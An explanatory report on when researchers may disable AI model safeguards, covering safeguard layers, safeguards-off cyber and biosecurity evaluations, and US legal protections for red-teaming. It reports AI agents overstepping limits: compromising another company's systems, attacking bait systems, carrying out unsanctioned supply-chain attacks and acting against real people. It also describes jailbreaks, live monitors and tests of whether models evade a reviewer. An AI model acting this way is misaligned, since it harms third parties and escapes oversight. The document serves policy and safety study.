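# When researchers may disable AI model safeguards, and who should approve it

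## What does it mean to disable a model's safeguards, and why do researchers do it?

Companies that offer large AI models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, build safeguards into them. A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving dangerous help, such as help with a cyberattack or with making a pathogen. Some research can't be done with those measures fully in place. A tester learns little about how much a model could help an attacker if the model refuses to answer, and filters meant to stop attackers can also block engineers who look for browser flaws in order to fix them. Safeguards-off research is any study done with safeguards bypassed, reduced or removed. The term covers both a graduate student who gets a public chatbot to break its rules and a government laboratory that receives a model with weakened safeguards before the ordinary version is released.

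Whether researchers need permission to disable a model's safeguards, and from whom, depends on which safeguards they disable, how they get access to the model, and what could go wrong.

### The layers of safeguards

A commercial model usually has several layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published while the company was preparing its GPT-6 Astra model for release, describes one such set.

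The innermost layer is refusal, a model's trained tendency to decline certain requests. It is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so any copy of the model includes it. Users can sometimes get around it with a bypass, or jailbreak, which is a way of getting help that the safeguards should block when the provider hasn't switched them off. On OpenAI's collection of bypass attempts for forbidden cyber help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

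Classifiers are programs, separate from the model, that check requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Some of OpenAI's classifiers use the model's internal activity instead of its text. Because a classifier runs separately, the company can turn it off for one tester without changing the model.

Account checks come next, and they make the other layers stricter or looser for a particular user. The model refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. OpenAI gives security workers it has vetted more access than the public gets.

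The outermost layer is monitoring. The company reviews past activity for abuse and acts against the people responsible. Monitoring can also be live. For Astra, a system of classifiers checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that looks unauthorized. Live monitoring guards against misconduct by the model as well as by the user.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, adds sandboxing to these layers, which means running a model inside an isolated computing environment. A sandbox limits what the model can reach, though it doesn't prevent dangerous answers. It therefore matters most when a researcher has removed the other layers.

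### Three ways to reach a model without its safeguards

A researcher with an ordinary account can try to bypass the safeguards of a public service. All the layers are still running, the company has not agreed to the testing, and it cannot easily tell a careful academic from a criminal. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) drew on a review of seven developers and found that none of them comprehensively protected outside testing. Their terms at the time did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security, and companies sometimes suspended people who reported flaws. The question to settle in this situation is whether a good purpose excuses breaking the terms.

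Other researchers work with a reduced-safeguard model, a version whose provider has deliberately switched off or loosened some safeguards for chosen users or tests. OpenAI (2026) explained in August that some outside cyber evaluations deliberately use lowered safeguards to measure the model's underlying capability rather than its ordinary behavior. The recipients are mostly evaluators, meaning people or organizations that test what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold, and vetted professionals, who get access through trusted access programs. Because the provider authorizes this access, the dispute is over whom it should choose, on what conditions, and whether it alone should pick the people who examine its product.

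An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Classifiers, account checks and monitoring stay on the developer's servers. The only safeguard included in the download is the model's tendency to refuse some requests, which anyone with the parameters can change. A license may set terms, but the developer cannot monitor or stop the work, so any approval has to come from elsewhere, such as the researcher's university.

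That third case matters more as open-weight models become more capable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI warned that this comparison does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the larger jumps that closed models made later in 2026. If they do, with a similar lag, a shrinking share of this research will depend on company permission.

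### Measuring what a model can do at worst

To measure the upper limit of a model's abilities, evaluators remove both its refusals and the classifiers, at least for the subject under test. AISI did this in an evaluation it published on December 1, 2026.

The test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model must break into and work through on its own. AISI named this one Zero Energy and modeled it on the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. It spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the country's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the range had no weak route planted for models to find, unlike earlier ranges.

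Three OpenAI models attempted the test with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of model use, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

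The speed of the change is clearest from AISI's previous test, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours. In April, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that made Zero Energy easier than a real target. The network had automatic security controls but no defenders watching and responding, so the test could not show whether the models would have escaped notice. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they started with roughly the access an attacker would have after first breaking in. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones, with no cloud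 systems and no real users. AISI nonetheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a pass shows what a model did in one environment, and it might do more with more time or better tools.

AISI would have missed nearly all of this if it had tested the models with their safeguards on. Nobody has reported such a run, but the models would most likely have refused or been blocked early and scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero even with its safeguards off, because it could not do the task with the time and prompts it had. With safeguards on, AISI could not have told whether a zero meant that the model was incapable or that a filter was working. It also would not have seen the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not observed in its ranges before.

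The difference matters because OpenAI bases the strength of its safeguards on what it believes a model could do without them. The company rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. One criterion for that level is the ability to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. AISI's result is outside evidence for the rating.

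Testing a model with its safeguards disabled does not directly show how the public product behaves. AISI's technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns in its abstract that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. An evaluator who wants to know what ordinary customers can extract from the service should test the version they use, with its safeguards on.

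Researchers can also leave safeguards on when testing a model with questions it will answer anyway. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, gave a practical virology test to four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards. Counting only the questions they answered, the safeguards made little difference, and the variants scored between about 59% and 62%. The human expert baseline was 21.6%.

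### Testing whether the safeguards hold

Much of this work is red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do. A red team testing the whole product needs a model with its safeguards on. Researchers need versions with loosened safeguards to measure how each layer of protection performs alone. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why testing the layers separately is useful.

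SecureBio received several versions of the same model from OpenAI in the three weeks before release. One of its tests measures whether a model will help someone get around the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders for dangerous sequences. The refusal rates were these:

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Full safeguards (three versions) | 100% |
| Biology classifiers off, early version | 2.1% |
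| Biology classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| All biology safeguards off | 0% |

An evaluator with access only to the fully guarded versions would have recorded a perfect score without learning that it came from the classifiers. The model itself refused almost none of the requests in this test, although earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request even with the classifiers off.

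The gap mattered even though the classifiers were catching every request, because an outsider may bypass a classifier, or a company may switch one off for trusted users, leaving only the model's refusals. Researchers who only want to check that the product as sold blocks a known list of requests can test the guarded model, since testing a loosened one wouldn't show them that.

### Doing legitimate work that filters block

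Some people want safeguards disabled only because the filters stop them from finding software flaws or studying a virus. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and some tasks with no obvious connection to security. It expected more of this disruption at launch than it ultimately wants.

One of OpenAI's own evaluations shows what defenders can lose when safeguards get in the way. The company built a test from 20 recently disclosed severe flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and had Astra turn them into working attacks. The model ran with the permissions of Daybreak Blue, an access level that OpenAI created for defensive security. During the test it discovered two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the maintainers. Work of this kind is valuable to defenders,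 but it is hard to tell from an attack just by reading it.

The account check is the layer that changes here. Thesis9 reports that for GPT-6.2's more permissive version, the company loosens refusals and classifiers for named people and keeps monitoring them. Similarly, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access among the safeguards for a life-science research model.

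A model with its safeguards on is enough for any task its filters allow, and a researcher can usually find out whether a task is allowed by trying it. The case for using a version with weaker safeguards is strongest when the researcher can name specific legitimate tasks that the filters blocked. Evaluators can also check whether filters block harmless requests. One of SecureBio's tests, for example, measures whether a model answers harmless biology questions as well as whether it refuses hazardous ones.

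### Studying how models misbehave

A model can do harm even without a malicious user, by pursuing its task in ways nobody authorized. Researchers who study this behavior need to observe it from start to finish, which they can't do if a live monitor halts the task.

OpenAI built such a study after agents in one of its cyber evaluations had compromised another company's systems. It took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and surrounded them with security systems as bait, which a model could attack instead of solving the problem. The safeguards ran in observation-only mode, recording events without interfering. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the bait in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is about the mildest form of safeguards-off research, since the researchers disabled only blocking and still had a record of what happened.

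Astra's clean result calls for some caution because AISI reported in late September that, in its own simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both findings can be true, since the two tests gave the model different opportunities to misbehave. Together they suggest that a model's good conduct in one simulation is a poor guide to its conduct in another.

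Researchers studying misbehavior must leave a safeguard in place when it is part of what they are studying. OpenAI also tested how models react when an automatic reviewer has just denied them an action. A model could stop, look for a safer approach, or try to get around the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around it. Anyone testing whether a company's monitor catches bad conduct in ordinary use must also leave that monitor on.

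### Three hazards for an approver to weigh

The first hazard is that the model may give dangerous answers. With every biology safeguard off, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on the DNA-screening task that its guarded versions refused outright, so the records of that test could help someone do harm. An approver would want to know who reads such records, where the evaluator stores them and whether the study needs the most hazardous questions. A small team with good security can contain this hazard fairly easily.

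Publishing a bypass method spreads the risk much further. Even if the method contains no dangerous facts, any reader with an account can use it to get the help that the safeguards blocked, until the provider fixes the flaw. If the model is open-weight, the provider can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Stanford HAI noted in 2025 that AI lacked the settled norms for disclosing flaws that ordinary software security has. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with industry partners on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. In the meantime, SecureBio offers a reasonable example to follow. It reported the missing refusals privately, confirmed the fix, and published on December 2, about two weeks after the model's release.

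The remaining hazard is that the model itself may cause harm during the experiment, when securing its answers or withholding the paper would come too late. This risk arises mainly with agents, which are models that run programs and use networks over many steps. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in one of the institute's evaluations in July had acted against real people. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. The relevant controls are isolation and live supervision, and AISI kept internet access off throughout Zero Energy.

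A single project can rank high on one hazard and low on another. AISI's Zero Energy test produced no bypass method, because nobody had to defeat the safeguards, but it let an agent capable of taking over a hardened network run for many hours. A student who persuades a public chatbot to answer requests it normally refuses runs almost no risk of that kind if the chatbot can only write text, but may still find a method that works for every other user. An approver would need to find out what AISI's agent could reach and who could stop it, and who will learn of the student's method and when.

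## Does US copyright law forbid getting past an AI safeguard?

US copyright law probably does not forbid a researcher from getting a public chatbot to break its rules just by typing requests. The answer is less clear if the researcher has to break encryption to reach the model. The relevant law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, largely to deter digital piracy. Some researchers were worried enough about it to seek an exemption for AI research in a rulemaking that ended in 2024. The US Copyright Office rejected the request, mainly because it concluded that section 1201 was not what hindered their research.

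### What section 1201 forbids

Section 1201 generally makes it unlawful to get past a technological measure that "effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. People often call such a measure a digital lock.

The ban covers software because US copyright law treats a computer program as a literary work. It therefore applies not only to the film on a disc but also to the code in a phone, a car or a hospital scanner, and to the programs that run an AI service. Whether copyright protects a model's parameters is unsettled, because training, not a human author, sets their values.

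A measure counts as a lock if people ordinarily need some information or process, such as a password or decryption key, applied with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. To circumvent the lock means to decrypt the work, or to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure, without the owner's authority. The ban does not cover acts the owner permits, so section 1201 did not prevent AISI and SecureBio from testing models whose safeguards OpenAI had switched off for them.

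A model's refusal fits this definition badly. Someone with an account already has permission to use the service, and the refusal only affects which answers the model gives. A user who rewords a request until the model complies never gains access to the code or the parameters, which stay on the company's servers. A classifier that blocks an answer fits the definition badly for much the same reasons.

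An AI company that shuts suspected jailbreakers out of its servers could still argue that its system is like the software in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). That software detected cheating programs in an online game and cut off the players who used them. The federal appeals court that covers California held that the software controlled access to parts of the game, and ruled against the seller of a program that evaded it. The court also held that a violation of section 1201 needs no link to copyright infringement. Another appeals court had required such a link in 2004, in a dispute over garage-door openers.

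The penalties are heavy enough to make a cautious university lawyer hesitate. A copyright owner can sue for either actual losses or $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention. If a court counted every automated prompt as a separate act, a test of 10,000 prompts would lead to at least $2 million in damages. Criminal charges require willful conduct for commercial advantage or private financial gain, and a first offense carries up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine. An academic who gives the results away therefore faces much less risk from prosecution than from a civil suit.

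### How the three-yearly exemptions work

Congress wrote some permanent exceptions into section 1201, including one for security testing. That exception requires authorization from the computer's owner or operator, so it offers little help to researchers whom a company has not authorized. Congress also created a procedure for granting temporary exemptions. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes this procedure as a fail-safe to keep the ban from blocking lawful uses of copyrighted works.

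The procedure runs every three years. People who want an exemption file a petition with the Copyright Office, which groups similar requests into proposed classes. It takes evidence from supporters, then from opponents, then from supporters again, and holds public hearings. The head of the Office, the Register of Copyrights, must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications. The Register then makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who issues the rule.

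Petitioners must show that the ban itself hinders a lawful use of a class of works, or is likely to in the next three years. Showing that the use is valuable isn't enough.

An exemption covers a class of works and a kind of use, such as getting past the lock on a 3D printer to use another company's material. Anyone who meets its conditions can rely on it without applying or giving notice. The Librarian of Congress granted two exemptions in the first round, in 2000, and more than two dozen in 2024.

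Each exemption expires after three years unless someone asks to renew it. Renewal is easy when nobody objects. In *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked* (2026), Weinberg describes filing a request in August to renew the 3D printer exemption and learning in October that no one had opposed it and the Copyright Office intended to renew. An exemption that let players with physical disabilities get past locks on video games to use other controllers lapsed in the last round because nobody petitioned to keep it.

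These temporary exemptions allow a person to get past a lock, but they don't lift section 1201's separate bans on supplying other people with tools for doing so. A laboratory that writes its own tool to break a lock is therefore in a stronger legal position than one that passes the tool to other laboratories. NTIA (2024) warned that most people who qualify for an exemption need someone else's help to use it, and that without such help the exemption may be useless in practice.

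### The exemption for security research

Security researchers had reason to want an exemption. In 2001 the recording industry's trade association warned Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, that presenting a paper on weaknesses in music watermarks could expose his team to legal action under the DMCA. The team withdrew the paper and did not present it until that August.

The Librarian granted a broad exemption for security research in 2015. It covered consumer devices, voting machines, land vehicles and certain medical devices that no patient was using, and most of it took effect a year later. The 2018 rule removed the limits on the type of device and the requirement that the work take place in a "controlled" environment, though the setting still had to be designed to avoid harm.

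The 2021 rule removed the requirement that the research break no other law. Until then, a researcher who violated the federal computer-crime statute could also lose the copyright exemption. The rule now includes a warning that the exemption is no defense under other laws.

The main conditions today are these:

- The researcher must have lawfully acquired the device on which the program runs, or have authorization from the owner or operator of the computer or network.
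- The only purpose must be to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith.
- The setting must be designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public.
- The researcher must use the findings mainly to make the devices or their users safer, and must not handle them in a way that helps people infringe copyright.

The requirement about the device or network sharply limits the exemption's use for AI. ChatGPT and Claude run on machines that their companies own or rent, so a researcher who tests them hasn't acquired the machine and needs the operator's authorization to qualify. The exemption is more useful for AI software on a device the researcher owns, such as a phone or a car.

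Evidence of what the exemption has changed is thin and consists mostly of examples. The best known is the Voting Village, an event that opened at the DEF CON security conference in 2017, where visitors took apart and broke into voting machines. The exemption had recently removed one legal obstacle to that work. It is hard to say how much of the later growth in security research the exemption caused, because companies were starting to pay outsiders for reports of flaws in the same years. Researchers still think the exemption is worth petitioning for. The petitioners for its renewal in 2026 include Specter, in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, and Blaze and Bellovin, in a petition with the same title. Matt Blaze helped organize the Voting Village.

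### The 2024 request for an AI exemption

In 2023, Jonathan Weiss of Chinnu, a consulting firm, petitioned the Copyright Office to let researchers get past locks on generative AI models to study bias. The Office made this Proposed Class 4, "Generative AI Research", and opened it for comment that October.

The Hacking Policy Council, a supporter that lobbies for legal protection of security research, then asked for a wider exemption that would cover good-faith research into whether AI systems are trustworthy. This would include tests for discriminatory and other harmful answers, which the security exemption doesn't clearly cover because a biased answer is not obviously a security flaw. Researchers from MIT, Princeton and Stanford also filed in support. Their main concern was that companies suspend the accounts of people who test models without permission, and that fear of legal action keeps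 others from trying.

HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security testers, also backed the request. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* explains why the worry about account bans involved section 1201. Banned researchers sometimes open new accounts or route their traffic through another server to continue, and HackerOne thought a company might call this circumvention.

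Copyright owners and organizations that license disc encryption opposed the proposed exemption. A representative of AACS LA, which licenses the encryption for Blu-ray, sat on the panel with HackerOne's representative at the online hearing on April 17, 2024. Such groups tend to resist any new exemption whose wording might also let people break the digital locks on films.

Two parts of the government sided with the researchers, at least in principle. The Justice Department's computer-crime section wrote in favor of protecting good-faith research on AI. NTIA supported an exemption modeled largely on the one for security research, but it doubted that several of the measures on the supporters' list were locks in the sense of section 1201. It asked the Register to rule explicitly on that point, because the uncertainty burdened important research, and to grant the exemption if the measures were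 locks, because the supporters had otherwise met their burden of proof. As a fallback, NTIA suggested interpreting the existing security exemption to cover at least some of this work.

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption in October 2024. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes the central reason, that the harms "arise from third-party control of online platforms" rather than from section 1201. If a company banned a student for jailbreaking its chatbot, for example, the student would still be banned with an exemption, because the company can close accounts whatever copyright law says. The rulemaking can only lift section 1201's prohibition, and that prohibition wasn't causing the problem, so the supporters had not met the legal test.

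Perlmutter did not dispute that the research was important, but suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to deal with it. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes the Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, telling reporters that the proposed research "simply is not within the scope of 1201." The Librarian adopted the whole recommendation, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024), and the rule took effect on October 28.

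The Register's position is convincing on account bans, which an exemption could not have undone. It is weaker on fear of lawsuits. A vague law harms researchers who avoid the work for fear of being sued, even if a court would eventually find that the law doesn't apply. NTIA recognized this problem, and a clear statement of whether the law covers each technique would have addressed it better than either a general refusal or a general exemption.

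### Why supporters called it a partial win

Researchers don't need an exemption from section 1201 if it doesn't cover their work, so supporters of the exemption could take some comfort from the reasoning even though they lost. If a company threatens a researcher under section 1201 for jailbreaking its chatbot, the researcher can now cite the Copyright Office's own account of the law.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* cautions that the decision is not an exemption and that good-faith AI research still has no clear safe harbor, meaning a promise or law that protects researchers who keep to stated rules. A judge could read section 1201 differently from the Copyright Office. The center, which runs the Hacking Policy Council, thinks section 1201 probably still forbids researchers to break encryption or copy protection on an AI system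 for purposes other than security.

The legal status of the main techniques is roughly as follows. Most of these entries are based on the wording of the law, the security exemption and the 2024 decision, not on court rulings.

| What the researcher does | Does section 1201 forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Tests a reduced-safeguard model with the provider's permission | No |
| Retrains an open-weight model so that it stops refusing | Probably not, since there is no lock on the download |
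| Rewords prompts until a public chatbot complies | Probably not |
| Opens a new account after a ban | Probably not, but this is less certain |
| Breaks encryption on AI software in a device they own, to find security flaws | Yes, unless the work meets the security exemption's conditions |
| Breaks the same encryption to study bias | Probably yes |
| Breaks into a company's servers to copy a model | Yes, if it means defeating a lock, and other laws forbid it too |

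The two entries about encryption show that the same act on the same device may be lawful or unlawful depending on what the researcher hopes to learn. Looking for ways to get past a model's safeguards resembles looking for security flaws, while studying whether the model treats women's loan applications differently does not. Measuring how much information a model can give about making pathogens falls between the two. NTIA's fallback would have settled some of these cases in the researchers' favor.

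Companies are testing how far section 1201 applies online. Google sued SerpAPI, a firm that automatically collects Google's search results, claiming that this violated section 1201. Techdirt, a technology-policy blog, reported in July 2026 that a judge had dismissed the suit but allowed Google to refile. Future rulings on what counts as a lock on an online service could also affect AI research.

### The 2027 round

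The U.S. Copyright Office is preparing the next set of exemptions. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives August 24, 2026, as the deadline for petitions. On October 28 the Office published its proposed rule, which sorted the requests for new, expanded or contested exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' comments are due on December 7, 2026, opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22, with hearings in the spring. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

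The security-research exemption is set for renewal, but the Librarian still has to issue the final rule. The Register intends to recommend keeping every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) lists good-faith security research among the exemptions on the fast track.

A new exemption for AI research looks unlikely in this round, though published accounts don't quite rule it out. Gayed names six of the ten classes: captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games (two classes) and repair. Van der Sar's *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content* describes petitions to make replacement copies of films and series. None of these concerns AI research, but neither account describes all ten classes, so a researcher counting on a new exemption would need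 to check the full list in the October notice. If nobody petitioned for one by August 24, the next regular opportunity will come in the round that ends in 2030.

One renewed exemption does involve AI. It lets researchers at nonprofit universities get past locks to analyze large collections of texts and films by computer. Gayed quotes the Office as confirming, in reply to a publishers' association, that this covers compiling data sets to train AI models. The exemption does not help anyone study the safeguards of a finished model.

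Device makers and entertainment groups opposed renewing the medical-device exemption, and the Office decided that their new evidence cast doubt on the old record. Supporters must now make their case again from the beginning, even though the federal appeals court in Washington had upheld the dismissal of a challenge to the exemption on September 1. AI companies could oppose the security exemption in the same way if they came to see it as a threat.

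The official who makes the final decision may also change. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed H.R. 6028, which would remove the Copyright Office from the Library of Congress. In Techdirt, Joe Mullin objects that the bill would make the office more political by transferring several powers to the Register and making the Register a presidential appointee. The bill still needed the Senate's approval.

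### What a class exemption can and can't do

The main advantage of a class exemption is that researchers don't need anyone's permission to use it, not even from the company whose product they intend to criticize. A graduate student has the same rights under it as a large security firm. The conditions are public and stay fixed for three years. NTIA wants to protect this independence by keeping damage to a manufacturer's reputation out of decisions about exemptions. That would matter for AI research, because a study that finds a serious flaw will almost always hurt someone's reputation.

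The same openness means that nobody reviews the hazard before the work begins. The security exemption requires a setting designed to avoid harm, but researchers judge for themselves whether theirs qualifies, and a court considers the question only if someone sues. That is tolerable when a person is examining the software in a single car, but it would be a poor way to supervise an agent that can take over a hardened network, since the damage could be done long before a judge heard the case. Copyright officials are not equipped to review the hazard either. Their job is to decide whether a ban obstructs lawful uses of copyrighted works, and they have no particular knowledge of pathogens or cyberattacks.

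An exemption also removes only one legal risk. A company can still enforce its terms of service and close accounts, and the exemption is no defense under the computer-crime statute. These are the larger obstacles for testers of hosted models, as the Register's reasoning in 2024 implied.

The three-year cycle is also slow for AI, and NTIA complained that it makes it hard for the rulemaking to keep up with fast-moving technology. The current round opened in June 2026, and OpenAI's models went from failing AISI's Zero Energy test to passing it before the first comments were due. An exemption written for a specific technique or type of model could be out of date before it took effect.

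A class exemption would be most useful for research on locked devices where the likely harm is small, such as testing whether an encrypted model in a phone gives some groups worse advice than others. The researcher would own the phone, no company could cut off access by closing an account, and the results would be of little use to an attacker. Section 1201 probably blocks that study, and the security exemption does not clearly cover it.

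## What protects researchers who test safeguards without the company's permission?

US law gives little protection to researchers who test a public AI service without permission. They depend mostly on the restraint of federal prosecutors and on companies' voluntary promises. Neither does much to stop a company from closing their accounts, the penalty they are most likely to face. In 2024 a group of researchers proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. Companies have since adopted parts of the promise not to sue, but much less of the promise not to ban.

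### What a researcher risks

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, forbids people to access a computer without authorization or to exceed the access they have. A violation can be a crime, and the injured company can also sue. People who jailbreak a public chatbot usually have an account, so a case against them would depend on whether the jailbreak exceeded the access their account gave them.

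In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Using permitted access for a forbidden purpose isn't enough. The ruling helps researchers who only type prompts into a service that anyone may use, but it helps less if their prompts extract another customer's data. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) warns that AI companies could still sue under the CFAA over unintended uses of their models, though it notes that the legal analysis is complicated.

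Breach of contract is easier to prove. Customers accept a company's terms of service when they open an account, and violating the usage policy, which lists forbidden uses, breaches those terms. But a company that sued would normally have to show what the breach cost it, and a few hundred jailbreak prompts cost very little.

A company can suspend an account without going to court. The researcher then loses access to the model for every other project, along with any prepaid credit. Longpre and colleagues reported that repeated suspensions without refunds can quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and that companies make it hard to open a new account by blocking the researcher's credit card and email address.

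### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. It defined this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability" in good faith. The definition also sets conditions on avoiding harm and using the findings for safety, which closely resemble those of the copyright exemption for security research.

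In a second change that matters just as much for AI, the department's prosecutors will decline most cases in which someone merely went beyond what a contract allowed, as the law firm Jones Day explained in *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022).

The definition of security research fits some work on safeguards well and other work badly. A researcher who gets a chatbot to write malware despite its safeguards has found a weakness in a protective measure, and can reasonably call it a security flaw. A student who shows that a model recommends lower salaries for women, or that it readily produces slurs about a religious group, may have an important result but hasn't found a way to break into anything.

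HackerOne had asked the department how the policy applied to AI. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said the policy had given security researchers welcome clarity but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The department had not issued further guidance when HackerOne published its own framework in January 2026.

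The student is still unlikely to face federal charges, because the department's position on contract terms applies whatever the research is about. The gap matters more to someone who does more than break a chatbot's rules, such as a researcher who gets into an unreleased model to test it for bias. That goes well beyond a breach of contract, and it would be hard to call it security research.

Researchers can't rely on the policy as they could on a statute. The department can change it without asking Congress, and it has no effect on civil suits under the CFAA, as a legal analysis on JD Supra pointed out in 2022. It also doesn't cover other crimes. In some places it is illegal to knowingly prompt a model for certain content, particularly some kinds of images, even to test whether the model will refuse. A company's promise not to sue over such a test doesn't prevent the state from prosecuting.

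### How often companies punish researchers

Few cases are public. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generator company Midjourney had suspended researchers doing public-interest work. Midjourney had done so most often. Longpre and colleagues withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't tell how many people were involved or whether the companies had good reasons.

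The paper does describe one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its authors. Southen concluded from his tests that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Midjourney's terms at the time also included a threat to users who knowingly infringed copyright: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." Southen was investigating copyright, not trying to get dangerous help, so his case is better evidence of how companies react to embarrassing findings than of how they react to jailbreaks.

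The paper describes no lawsuit by an AI company against someone for testing a model. The closest case is The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI. When OpenAI sought to have claims dismissed, it alleged that the newspaper's research into the model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was the defendant, but a university lawyer might still note that it had called prompting hacking.

A more recent suspension involved security work done with a model, not a test of its safeguards. On October 23, 2026, OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher known online as @log4j for "cyber abuse". He had been using OpenAI's service to help take apart the software of his own Samsung television, and he lost access to about $500 in credit. While the account was closed, an OpenAI researcher said publicly that such blocks were mostly accidents, because the line was hard to draw. OpenAI restored the account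 after 11 days and apologized for having "incorrectly deactivated" it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). By then the case had caused an outcry online, and a less prominent researcher might have waited longer.

Companies close so many accounts that they probably ban some legitimate researchers by mistake. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. If one in every 10,000 of those bans wrongly removed a legitimate researcher, that would be 145 people. Nobody outside the company can say whether the true number is higher or lower.

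Longpre and colleagues also report informal discussions with their peers about the research that people avoid. The participants described researchers who wait for someone else to try a kind of test first, or who choose milder topics because they might lose their accounts over a vivid demonstration. Some share findings only with close contacts. This evidence is limited because the participants wanted better protection themselves, and the discussions left out researchers whom the risk had deterred altogether. Longpre and colleagues also acknowledged that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. Fear of suspension has plausibly changed what people study, but no one has measured by how much.

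### The 2024 proposal for a safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two voluntary commitments: a legal safe harbor against lawsuits and a technical safe harbor against suspensions.

Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows established rules for reporting flaws. The promise would cover tests for every kind of output the usage policy forbids, including hate speech and malware. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. If it disputed a researcher's good faith, the researcher would have to be able to justify the work, in court if necessary.

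With that promise alone, the company could still close the researcher's account. The technical safe harbor is meant to prevent this, and the paper suggests two ways to run it.

One proposal is to let outside institutions decide which researchers get protected accounts. A university, nonprofit or government body would approve its own researchers and give them access through its API keys, codes that identify who is using a model. The company could trace misuse to the institution, which would be responsible for it. The University of Michigan had already acted as this kind of intermediary for independent research on Meta's social media data.

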